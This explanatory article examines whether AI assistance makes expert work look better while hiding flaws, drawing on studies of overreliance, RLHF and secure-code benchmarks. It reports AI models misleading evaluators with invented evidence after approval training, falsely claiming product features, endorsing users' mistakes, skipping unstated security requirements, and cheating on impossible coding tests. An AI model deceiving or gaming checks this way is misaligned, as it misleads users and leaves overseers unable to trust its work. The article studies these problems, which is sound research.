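# Does AI assistance polish expert work while lowering its real quality?

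## What does it mean for work to look better and be worse?

Professionals in many fields now use AI assistants to draft code, papers, reports and legal documents. The writing tends to read well, and the code tends to run on the first try. Researchers in software security, medicine, human-computer interaction and AI safety are trying to find out whether the quality of the work has improved as much as its appearance, and whether reviewers can still tell when it hasn't.

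Suppose someone asks an AI coding agent for a function that unpacks an uploaded zip archive and saves the contents in a folder. They try a few archives, the files turn up where they should, and the job looks done. But the function may still let an attacker write files outside that folder, because a zip archive stores a path for every file and the format doesn't restrict that path. *Arbitrary file access during archive extraction ("Zip Slip")*, a documentation page for GitHub's code scanner, gives the example of an entry named `..\sneaky-file`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". If the function simply appends that name to its output folder, `c:\output`, it writes the file to `c:\sneaky-file`. An attacker can use this to alter files the function should never touch and so change how the machine behaves. The function can prevent this by working out the full path first and refusing the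 entry unless the path still begins with the output folder.

Ordinary archives contain no such names, so a user who tests only whether the importer works sees nothing wrong. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) use this kind of flaw in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* to explain why they test AI-written code for security as well as function.

The importer has good surface quality and poor substantive quality. Surface quality, or polish, is whatever a reader can judge quickly, such as fluent prose, tidy code or a program that runs. Substantive quality is whether the work is correct, secure and sound, which may take expertise or time to establish. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit even though the program works in normal use. The Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, lists it as CWE-22 (path traversal).

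The harder work is to check, the more its apparent quality can differ from its real quality. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) distinguish crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, but anyone can see whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks where human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists widely and wrongly believed carried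 light. Adding reviewers helps against random mistakes but does little against systematic ones, because the reviewers share them.

The importer doesn't fit this scheme neatly. "Unpack the archive into this folder" is crisp, but "Let no archive do any harm" becomes crisp only once somebody has thought of the attack and written a test for it, and thinking of the attack takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that some research tasks appear crisp but contain many judgement calls. How easy the missing check is to spot also depends on who is looking. A security engineer might see it in seconds, while the person who asked for the importer might never find it.

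Overreliance means accepting AI output that one should have rejected or checked. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it more narrowly as accepting incorrect advice, and defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The paper also distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, since a person can distrust a system and still have to use it. Under the narrow definition, someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95 times in 100 overrelies only five times, although they did the same thing in all hundred cases. A high rate of correct decisions therefore does not show that anyone was exercising judgement. This research also provides little evidence about experts so far, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

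Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, is one cause of overreliance. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before chatbots. Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, reproduced in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person acts on a machine's wrong instruction. A developer who assumes the importer is safe because the assistant mentioned no danger has made an omission error. Fluent, confident text might well strengthen the bias, but the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible and found no study that had tested it directly.

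Deskilling is a decline in what people can do unaided after they come to rely on a tool. Berzin and Topol, whose terms appear in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguish it from never-skilling, where a trainee never develops the ability, and mis-skilling, where someone learns the tool's errors as if they were knowledge. Never-skilling could go on for years at a hospital or software firm without any of the senior staff getting worse.

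### Four claims that people run together

The complaint that AI makes work look better and be worse combines at least four claims, each of which can be true without the others. AI output may contain more flaws than the work it replaces, and those flaws may be harder to see. People may also check AI output less, and they may become worse at checking.

An assistant that left a syntax error in half its programs would produce more flaws than a competent programmer, but everyone would notice them at once because the programs would not run. If two programmers make equally many mistakes, but one writes code that crashes while the other forgets path checks, equally careful and skilled reviewers will catch far more of the first programmer's mistakes.

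Checking less is a change in the reader's behavior, and it could happen even if every draft were perfect. It is not always a mistake, because a source that has become more reliable needs less checking. It does harm when checking falls faster than the flaws do. Experiments, including a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, provide evidence that people defer to wrong suggestions, though deferring to a suggestion is not quite the same as skipping a check. Loss of skill happens more slowly, and it would show up even if the tool were switched off and the draft were written by a human.

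A study may establish one of these claims without testing the others. Counting flaws requires a grader independent of the reviewers, such as a program that launches the attack. To test whether AI flaws are harder to see, an experimenter has to hide who wrote each draft and give the same reviewers equal time with both kinds. Reduced checking can be measured by the minutes reviewers spend, the tests they run and the references they open. Measuring deskilling requires taking the tool away after months of use and testing what skill remains. If a study reports only that reviewers missed more flaws in AI-assisted work, then hidden flaws, reduced checking and lost skill all remain possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. Better tests, for example, help with hidden flaws but do little for lost skill.

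### Worse than what?

A flaw rate with no human baseline cannot show that AI lowered quality. Suppose testers find an exploitable flaw in 30 of 100 AI-written programs. The AI has raised quality if professionals given the same instructions and hours leave such flaws in 40 of 100 programs, but lowered it if they leave them in only 10. Even without that comparison, the flaw rate can show that the code is dangerous to ship, which is often useful to know.

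The work of an expert using AI can be compared with that of the expert alone or the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it human augmentation when people with AI do better than people alone, and human-AI synergy when they also do better than the AI alone. They illustrate the difference with experiments that changed the task but kept the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are weaker than the AI at a task are also poor at knowing when to overrule it. If this hypothesis holds, review by anyone other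 than a real expert is less reliable.

The average across many experiments looks more like the hotel reviews. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and pool 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53). In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, and the human audits of the AI agents' work were small.

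The 0.53 pools gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, so it does not prove that AI improves substantive quality. A faster report and a more correct report both count as better performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that putting such gains on one scale does not make them equivalent. The pooled figures also don't measure what happens to skill over the longer term.

Testing whether AI assistance lowers the quality of expert work requires comparing experts who use AI with comparable experts who work without it. The score of AI working alone is relevant to a separate decision about whether to keep the expert involved at all.

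Even with a human baseline, a comparison can be flawed. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, ask for "species-fair" tests, a term from Firestone's work on comparing human and machine performance. Such tests give humans and models the same task, instructions and computing environment, and compare models with people of similar skill. Published comparisons often don't meet these conditions. Cotroneo and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 code samples, but they prompted the models with descriptions and function signatures extracted from the finished human code, so the models arguably started from a different task. Licorish and colleagues gave humans and models the same prompts for 72 tasks, but one person wrote all of the human code. Egli and Balebako find that such studies contradict one another on whether humans or models write more secure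 code, which is unsurprising given their uneven designs.

### Flaw rate, catch rate and volume

Better drafts can lead to worse results, as in this invented example. Experts write 100 drafts unaided, and 20 contain a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 60% of the flawed drafts and have them repaired, which leaves 8. When the experts use an AI assistant, only 14 of their next 100 drafts are seriously flawed, but reviewers catch just 35% of those, because the flaws are harder to see or the reviewers are less careful. That leaves an average of 9.1 flawed drafts after review.

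The residual error rate is the share of work that is still seriously flawed after review. When reviewers repair what they catch, it equals the flaw rate multiplied by the share of flaws that reviewers miss:

residual error rate = flaw rate × (1 − catch rate)

In the example, the share of work still flawed after review rises from 8% to 9.1%, even though the experts are writing better drafts. With assistance, 14% of drafts are flawed, so the break-even point is where 14 × (1 − catch rate) = 8, a catch rate of about 43%. Reviewers' catch rate can therefore fall from 60% to 43% before the assistant does any net damage. If reviewers throw flawed drafts away instead of repairing them, the residual rate is a share of fewer drafts and the break-even catch rate drops to about 39%, which is still above the example's 35%.

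The same calculation can also give the opposite result. If an assistant doubled the number of flawed drafts to 40, but its errors were so crude that reviewers caught 90% of those drafts, only 4 would get through. The finished work would be better than unaided work, even though the drafts were far worse. Anyone who calls AI-assisted work "worse" therefore has to specify whether they mean before or after review. A benchmark that scores raw AI output measures only its quality before review.

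Volume changes the picture again. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents can produce research faster and in larger quantities, which raises the total number of errors and also puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. If the experts in the example use the assistant to write twice as much, and the rates stay the same, the count of missed flaws doubles as well:

| | Unaided | Assisted | Assisted, double output |
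|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flawed drafts | 20 | 14 | 28 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Flawed drafts that slip through | 8 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Residual error rate | 8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

To hold the count at 8 with double the output, reviewers would have to catch about 71% of the flawed drafts. They caught 60% of the flawed drafts written without AI, and without more reviewers, they now have half as much time for each draft.

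The rate of flawed drafts matters to someone who picks up a single report, while the count matters to a company that an attacker can enter through any one of its programs. The doubled output also contains about 182 sound drafts, compared with 92 from the unaided experts. Those extra sound drafts might justify the extra flawed ones for internal summaries, but probably not for archive importers on a public server.

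## Why might AI improve the look of work more than its substance?

An AI assistant makes finished work worse if it adds flaws or causes reviewers to miss more of them. There are reasons to expect both: people leave requirements out of their requests, developers train models on the approval of human raters, and polished presentation now takes little effort. Other features of the same models and training methods make both less likely.

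### Requests leave things out

The user who asked for the archive importer didn't mention path checks, perhaps because they had never heard of them. A model could therefore do everything they asked and still write an exploitable program, and they probably won't test for anything they didn't think to request.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for insecure AI code. In a capability failure, the model can't implement the required protection. In a specification failure, it can, but it doesn't infer that the protection is required. Stating the requirement should fix specification failures but not capability failures.

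He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *SWE-Gate*, using 303 bug-repair tasks from 75 open-source Python projects. Each task had an extra requirement, adapted from real code-review comments, that a working repair could still violate. Most of these requirements concerned things like error messages and data formats rather than security. The agents attempted every task with and without seeing the requirement, and hidden tests checked for it in both cases. Among GPT-5.5's working repairs, 54.6% met the requirement when the instructions left it out and 70.5% when they included it. Telling the agent about the requirement therefore eliminated roughly a third of the misses. The rest need another explanation, because the agent violated the requirement even when told about it. Each model had only one try per task, so this split is rough.

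Farinha tested security directly by having an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 write code for 59 Python tasks, with and without relevant requirements from a security manual Farinha had written. The requirements raised the share of tasks that passed every security test from 44% to 78%. But the number that were both secure and fully working rose only from 12 to 18, which could be chance. On a second benchmark, which attacks complete web applications, 17 of 28 were secure and working without the requirements and 18 with them, mostly because the stricter code failed more functional tests. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, so it failed a test that used "pass1". That is arguably the test's fault, but it shows why security and function have to be scored together.

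AI agents can introduce new flaws as well as forget requirements. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 cases in which agents' code passed its checks but did not meet the task's security goal. In 52 of them, the agent added a vulnerability that was not in the original code.

People also overlook requirements that nobody states. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) cites lab studies by Naiakshina and colleagues in which no computer science student stored passwords securely unless explicitly asked to. A user who forgets to ask for security might therefore do better with a model, which was trained on far more security advice than most students have read.

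Models supply some of the requirements that users forget to state. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, wrote prompts that stated only half of the 20 requirements for each task, then checked whether three models met the other half anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. These models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini) are old now, and the tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Still, the pattern is a concern for anyone who relies on a model's defaults, because the models were best at supplying things a reader notices at once. A missing path check is harder to notice, since it matters only when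 an archive contains a hostile file name.

Users can't easily tell when a model has guessed. Running the same request several times and looking for disagreement would often miss a guess. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that all ten attempts produced equivalent programs on 50% to 73% of deliberately incomplete tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Users also can't prevent guesses simply by listing every requirement they can think of, because Yang and colleagues found that adding more requirements to a prompt could lower accuracy by 19%.

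### Raters reward what convinces them

A newly trained language model only predicts how text continues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn it into an assistant. Developers have people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that reproduces those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model stands in for the raters because people can't rate every answer during training, and it reproduces their blind spots along with their good judgement.

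In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the final step fully reaches its goal, the new chance of each answer is proportional to:

old chance × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model gives a plain, correct answer 90% of the time and a fluent, wrong one 10% of the time. Hurried raters prefer the wrong answer in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. Training then raises the wrong answer's share from 10% to 23% with β at 1, and to 69% with β at 3. If the raters had time to check and preferred the correct answer by the same margin, the same training would instead cut the wrong answer's share to about 4% with β at 1, and to under 1% with β at 3.

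Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this and apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They also tested publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts that contained a user's mistake, the models scored answers that agreed with the mistake higher on average than answers that corrected it. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of many answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Approval training therefore pushed towards the truth on most of the prompts in this test, but it is still a concern that it pushed the wrong way on about a third.

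Training that removes errors can still leave the remaining ones harder to catch on average. Imagine that 100 drafts contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, each in a different draft, and that raters penalize only the obvious kind. Training removes nine of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones would catch 55% of the flawed drafts before training and 26% after. But the number of flawed drafts they miss would fall from 9 to 8.1, so the finished work would be slightly better. A lower catch rate can therefore be a side effect of better drafts. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this concentration of errors in alignment research, where the flaws that reviewers miss may be the ones that matter.

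### What Wen and colleagues found, and how far to trust it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this mechanism, suggests that approval training also makes wrong answers more convincing. The experiment used two models of about seven billion parameters each, which was small even then. One, based on Llama 2, answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems.

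The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on users' comparisons of different models' answers on the site Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests.

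For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group consisted of professional experts. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

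Correctness barely changed, while approval and evaluator error both rose:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers they approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

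The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it doesn't merely reflect the removal of easy mistakes. Evaluators also didn't spend less time checking after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Of the four claims in the complaint about AI, these results support the claim that flaws are harder to see, and they rule out reduced checking fairly well. The reading task was also hard. Before RLHF, evaluators did only a little better than a coin toss, and after RLHF with the task-specific reward they did worse than one.

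On the reading task, the RLHF model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong conclusions. Its programs were less tidy than the earlier model's, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The earlier model's program was also wrong and passed 58% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. Evaluators relied on whether a program ran correctly on a few simple inputs, and the training had improved that part of surface quality.

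Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since examined the experiment's code, and in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, they report that the training setup cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. On those examples, the model couldn't learn to be right and the reward model couldn't reward it for being right, so training could only improve how the argument sounded. The setup also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

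The critics reran the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the new model but withheld the passages, as in the original setup, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human evaluations, the task-specific reward or the full programming experiment, so they have overturned part of one result and cast doubt on the rest.

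In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people without time to check long documents. That is a reasonable defence of a narrower claim. The experiment shows what can happen when raters can't check the work and the model can't learn to do it properly. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the model usually has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

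Later work also finds problems when raters can't check a model's claims. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant whose customers could see a product's price but not its features. When the assistant had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had that feature 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When it had been told that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's estimated internal beliefs did not worsen to the same degree, which suggests that it still had the facts but no longer reported them reliably. The model was again small (Llama 3, with eight billion parameters) and trained for immediate user satisfaction, and another AI classified its claims.

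### Automatic checks reward correctness, up to a point

For mathematics and much of programming, developers can reward a model based on automatic checks instead of human approval. The model is rewarded only when its answer passes a test, such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests, so a fluent but invalid proof gets no reward.

Wen and colleagues tried this too. When they rewarded correct reading answers and programs that passed every test in the benchmark, correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less than under the original rewards. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence also came to match their accuracy more closely.

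In the programming half of the experiment, the outcome depended on how much of the task the automatic tests covered. Both versions used such tests as the reward, and no human scored anything during training. The model produced programs that fooled people when it was rewarded on only the two simplest tests per problem. It produced more correct programs when the reward used the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

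If developers train a model on tests of whether an importer unpacks files, a version that omits the required path check still earns full marks. *TestJack* (2026) similarly argues that coding agents may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because rewards based on tests give no credit for untested behaviour. A model may also cheat to pass the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure for coding tasks that are impossible to complete, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Automatic checking should therefore widen the gap in quality between tested and untested behaviour, even as the average program improves.

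### Polish used to take work

Readers have long treated good presentation as a sign of care. Someone who spent weeks revising a paper had probably thought about its argument too, and a careless author was less likely to bother. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it takes effort that not everyone will make.

Suppose half of all manuscripts are sound. If 80% of the sound ones are well written but only 20% of the unsound ones are, a well-written manuscript has an 80% chance of being sound. Now suppose everyone uses an AI assistant and those figures rise to 95% and 90%. A well-written manuscript then has only a 51% chance of being sound, compared with 50% for one picked at random. The research is no worse, and the assistant has introduced no errors. But readers have lost a quick way to sort manuscripts, and those who keep using it will trust too many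 unsound ones.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, make this argument about research papers and report that the link between complex writing and quality has reversed in AI-assisted manuscripts. Making polish easier would weaken the link, as in the example, but reversing it takes another cause, perhaps that researchers with weaker papers rely more on the assistant. Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that editors may fall back on an author's reputation or institution, which would hurt the outsiders whom AI writing tools help most.

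Faster drafting also frees time. Suppose a report takes eight hours to draft and two to check, and an assistant cuts the drafting to three hours. The expert could check for seven hours and still finish in ten, which should catch mistakes that two hours would miss. Or they could write two reports in the same ten hours and check each for two hours, as before. The assistant doesn't determine which they will do. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted AI later posted 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the archive, so at least some of the time probably goes into more papers. However, the comparison was observational and did not measure how much researchers checked their work.

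### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true at once, in different proportions for different kinds of work. They do predict different things:

| If this matters | Studies should find |
|---|---|
| Users leave requirements out | AI code works far more often than it is secure, and naming the missing requirement narrows the gap |
| Models supply what users forget | People with little security knowledge write safer code with an assistant than similar people do without one |
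| Approval training rewards persuasion | Reviewers who put in the same effort approve more wrong answers, above all on tasks that raters could not check |
| Automatic checks reward correctness | Quality rises fastest where tests are thorough and lags on properties that no test covers |
| Polish has become cheap | Good writing says less about substance than it used to, even if average substance hasn't changed |
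| Experts put saved time into checking | Experts with an assistant spend longer checking each piece of work and let fewer errors through |

Reviewers might miss more flaws in AI drafts because AI is trained to win approval, or because it makes polished prose easy to produce. A study that finds only that reviewers miss more flaws can't show which explanation is right. An experimenter could separate the two by having an editor bring flawed human drafts up to the same standard of prose as flawed AI drafts. If reviewers still miss more flaws in the AI drafts, fluent writing alone can't be the reason.

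## How secure is the code that AI models write on their own?

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a new autocomplete tool for programmers, on tasks they chose because a careless solution would leave a security hole. About 40% of the programs it wrote for these tasks were vulnerable. The researchers checked the programs with a code scanner and by reading them, but did not attack them. Papers on AI and security, including one by Wu and colleagues, still cite the 40% figure, though the model is long out of use. Models now write much longer programs, and the better benchmarks attack those programs to test them, but the tasks are still chosen for their risk.

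### Why researchers attack the code

A functional test gives a program ordinary input and checks the result, while a security test attacks the program. For the archive importer, the security test uploads a zip file with a hostile entry such as `..\sneaky-file` and checks whether a file has appeared outside the folder.

Running a scanner that compares source code with known insecure patterns takes less effort, but scanners miss any weakness that matches no pattern. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early benchmark of Copilot's code in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%. Scanners also raise false alarms. Wu and colleagues found another problem when they tried to reuse an existing set of security tests. Many of the tests searched the source code for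 a keyword or an error message, so a vulnerable program could pass if the right words appeared in a comment.

A security score also means little by itself, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. Researchers therefore run functional and security tests on each program and count it as a success only if it passes both.

Attacks are also a limited test, because they can prove that a program is vulnerable but not that it would withstand a different attack. The true share of secure programs is therefore probably lower than the benchmarks report. An attack can also produce the same output from a safe program and an unsafe one. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two programs that return the same empty result when someone requests a forbidden file. One refuses the request, and the other tries to open the file and happens to fail. To tell them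 apart, Patir and colleagues record what each program does as it runs and have a language model judge the record, so their scores depend on that model's judgement.

### Measuring the gap

The functionality-security gap is how often a model's code works, minus how often it both works and passes the security tests:

gap = share that works − share that works and is secure

The conditional vulnerability rate looks only at the working programs and asks how many of them are insecure:

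conditional vulnerability rate = (working programs − working and secure programs) / working programs

The two can move differently, as these invented models show:

| Out of 100 programs | Old model | New model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 70 | 95 | 20 |
| Work and are secure | 40 | 65 | 5 |
| Gap | 30 points | 30 points | 15 points |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 43% | 32% | 75% |

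The new model has the same gap as the old one, but it gives users far more programs that are secure, and its working programs are less likely to be vulnerable. The weak model has the smallest gap only because so little of its code works. The share of working programs that are vulnerable is closer to what matters to someone who ships a program after seeing that it works.

### Newer models are safer, but some flaws come back

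Santos de Moura and colleagues measured the gap in 32 models from seven families: OpenAI's, Google's and five Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). For each family they took three successive releases, along with smaller, cheaper versions where these existed. They used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. In each task, the model completes one function that does something risky, such as unpacking an archive, from a description that never mentions security. Each model attempted each task 100 times, which gave the researchers 380,800 programs to run and attack.

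In every model family, the newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest did. But none of them closed the gap, which ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro among the newest flagships. OpenAI's gap was 30 points with GPT-4o, and all of the improvement came by GPT-5.

Google's models resemble the invented old and new models above. The share of their programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, while the gap fell only from about 31 points to 28. The same figures imply that working and secure programs rose from about 38% of the total to 66%, and that the conditional vulnerability rate fell from about 44% to 30%. The newer models are therefore safer in the ordinary sense of the word, although an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues had summed up this kind of result as "smarter, but not safer". Some of the improvement may not be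 real, since CWEval is older than most of these models and its tasks may have been in their training data.

Some weaknesses never went away, and familiarity with the benchmark can't explain them. Nearly all the models write a user's text into a log file without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries, and nearly all make the same mistake with web response headers. The fix is one extra step. GPT-5 included it in more than half of its working programs for the header tasks, but OpenAI's next release lost part of that gain.

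Other flaws have returned after earlier models avoided them. When a task called for searching a text, older flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the user's exact words. The newest ones write code that treats the search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This makes the search more capable, but it also lets an attacker send a pattern that ties up the server. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model, writes less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakness types that cause the most trouble. Several types were tested with only one or two tasks, so any single reversal might be a quirk of the task, but a developer who upgrades can't assume that the new model's code will be more secure in every respect.

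Security also depends heavily on what the programming language and the prompt make easy. In tasks that involved checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable, compared with 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. For archive extraction, the models copied an example without a path check from the prompt into their C and C++ programs. The Python programs called the standard extraction function without its filter, while most of the Go programs, for which there was no example to copy, included a check.

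### One task, from construction to verdict

CWEval's functions are about ten lines long. Wu and colleagues test agents on longer code inside real projects. Their *Last Secure Code Benchmark* starts from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each one, an agent has three separate tasks, which are to fill in a function, write a whole file and rebuild a large part of the project. The missing code averages 155 lines in the smallest kind of task and 4,120 in the largest.

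One of the 450 tasks concerns a Java program that stores configuration settings and can import them from a zip archive of files in YAML, a common text format for settings. Some YAML parsers can create objects of Java classes named in the file, so a malicious file can make the server do things its owner never intended.

Security experts built this scenario from a flaw in their own companies' code. They supplied a vulnerable version of the program, a fixed version and two sets of tests. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. The team then deleted the file that handles importing. They also deleted compiled copies and the project's version history, which might have revealed the answer. Finally, they ran the vulnerable code with the text of the fix pasted in as comments to check that it still failed the security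 tests.

An AI agent that hadn't seen the fix wrote a specification of the missing file. A second agent that had seen the fix removed anything that hinted at it or required the flaw, and a human expert checked the result. The final specification requires each entry to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" and leaves the choice of parser open.

Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, read the specification and eleven other files and wrote a 207-line replacement. It also wrote its own tests, used them to find and fix a bug that would have reported a corrupt archive as a successful import, and finished with 33 passing checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, which uploaded archives whose entries named Java classes. Kimi-K3 had used the parser's default settings, and three of the archives created a file on the server while the fourth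 made the server contact an outside address.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's safe setting and passed everything. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's file didn't compile. Kimi-K3 tested thoroughly and caught a subtle bug, which would have given a user watching it good reason to be impressed, but none of its 33 checks used hostile input.

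Over all 450 tasks, most working programs were vulnerable:

| Agent's model | Works | Works and is secure | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

Qwen3.8-Max also helped write the tests and specifications. It finished third, so this doesn't seem to have given it much of an advantage.

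The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts were working and secure. The defence is often a line that careful programmers would write anyway, such as one that stops a loop when a list is empty. The agents did worst where security depends on a policy that nobody wrote down. In one task, a server fetches whatever address a user supplies, including addresses of files on its own disk. All six models wrote code that would read any file on the machine, instead of only those in one folder. On tasks where the risk was exposing private information, under 1% of attempts succeeded. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well and do little to anticipate attacks.

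### What a score of 25% does and doesn't mean

GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of 13 points on CWEval and 64 points on Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The gap depends so much on the choice of tasks that neither figure is the model's "real" gap.

Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. For the tasks drawn from public vulnerabilities, they ranked candidates by the number of files and lines in the fix and by the size of the project, then took the hardest in each language while making sure every weakness type appeared. A program also has to withstand every attack in its security suite. The results are good evidence of how agents handle difficult, security-critical code, but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary request produces a vulnerable program.

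Testing with famous flaws may also worsen the models' results in a way that testing with new code would not. The team's experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

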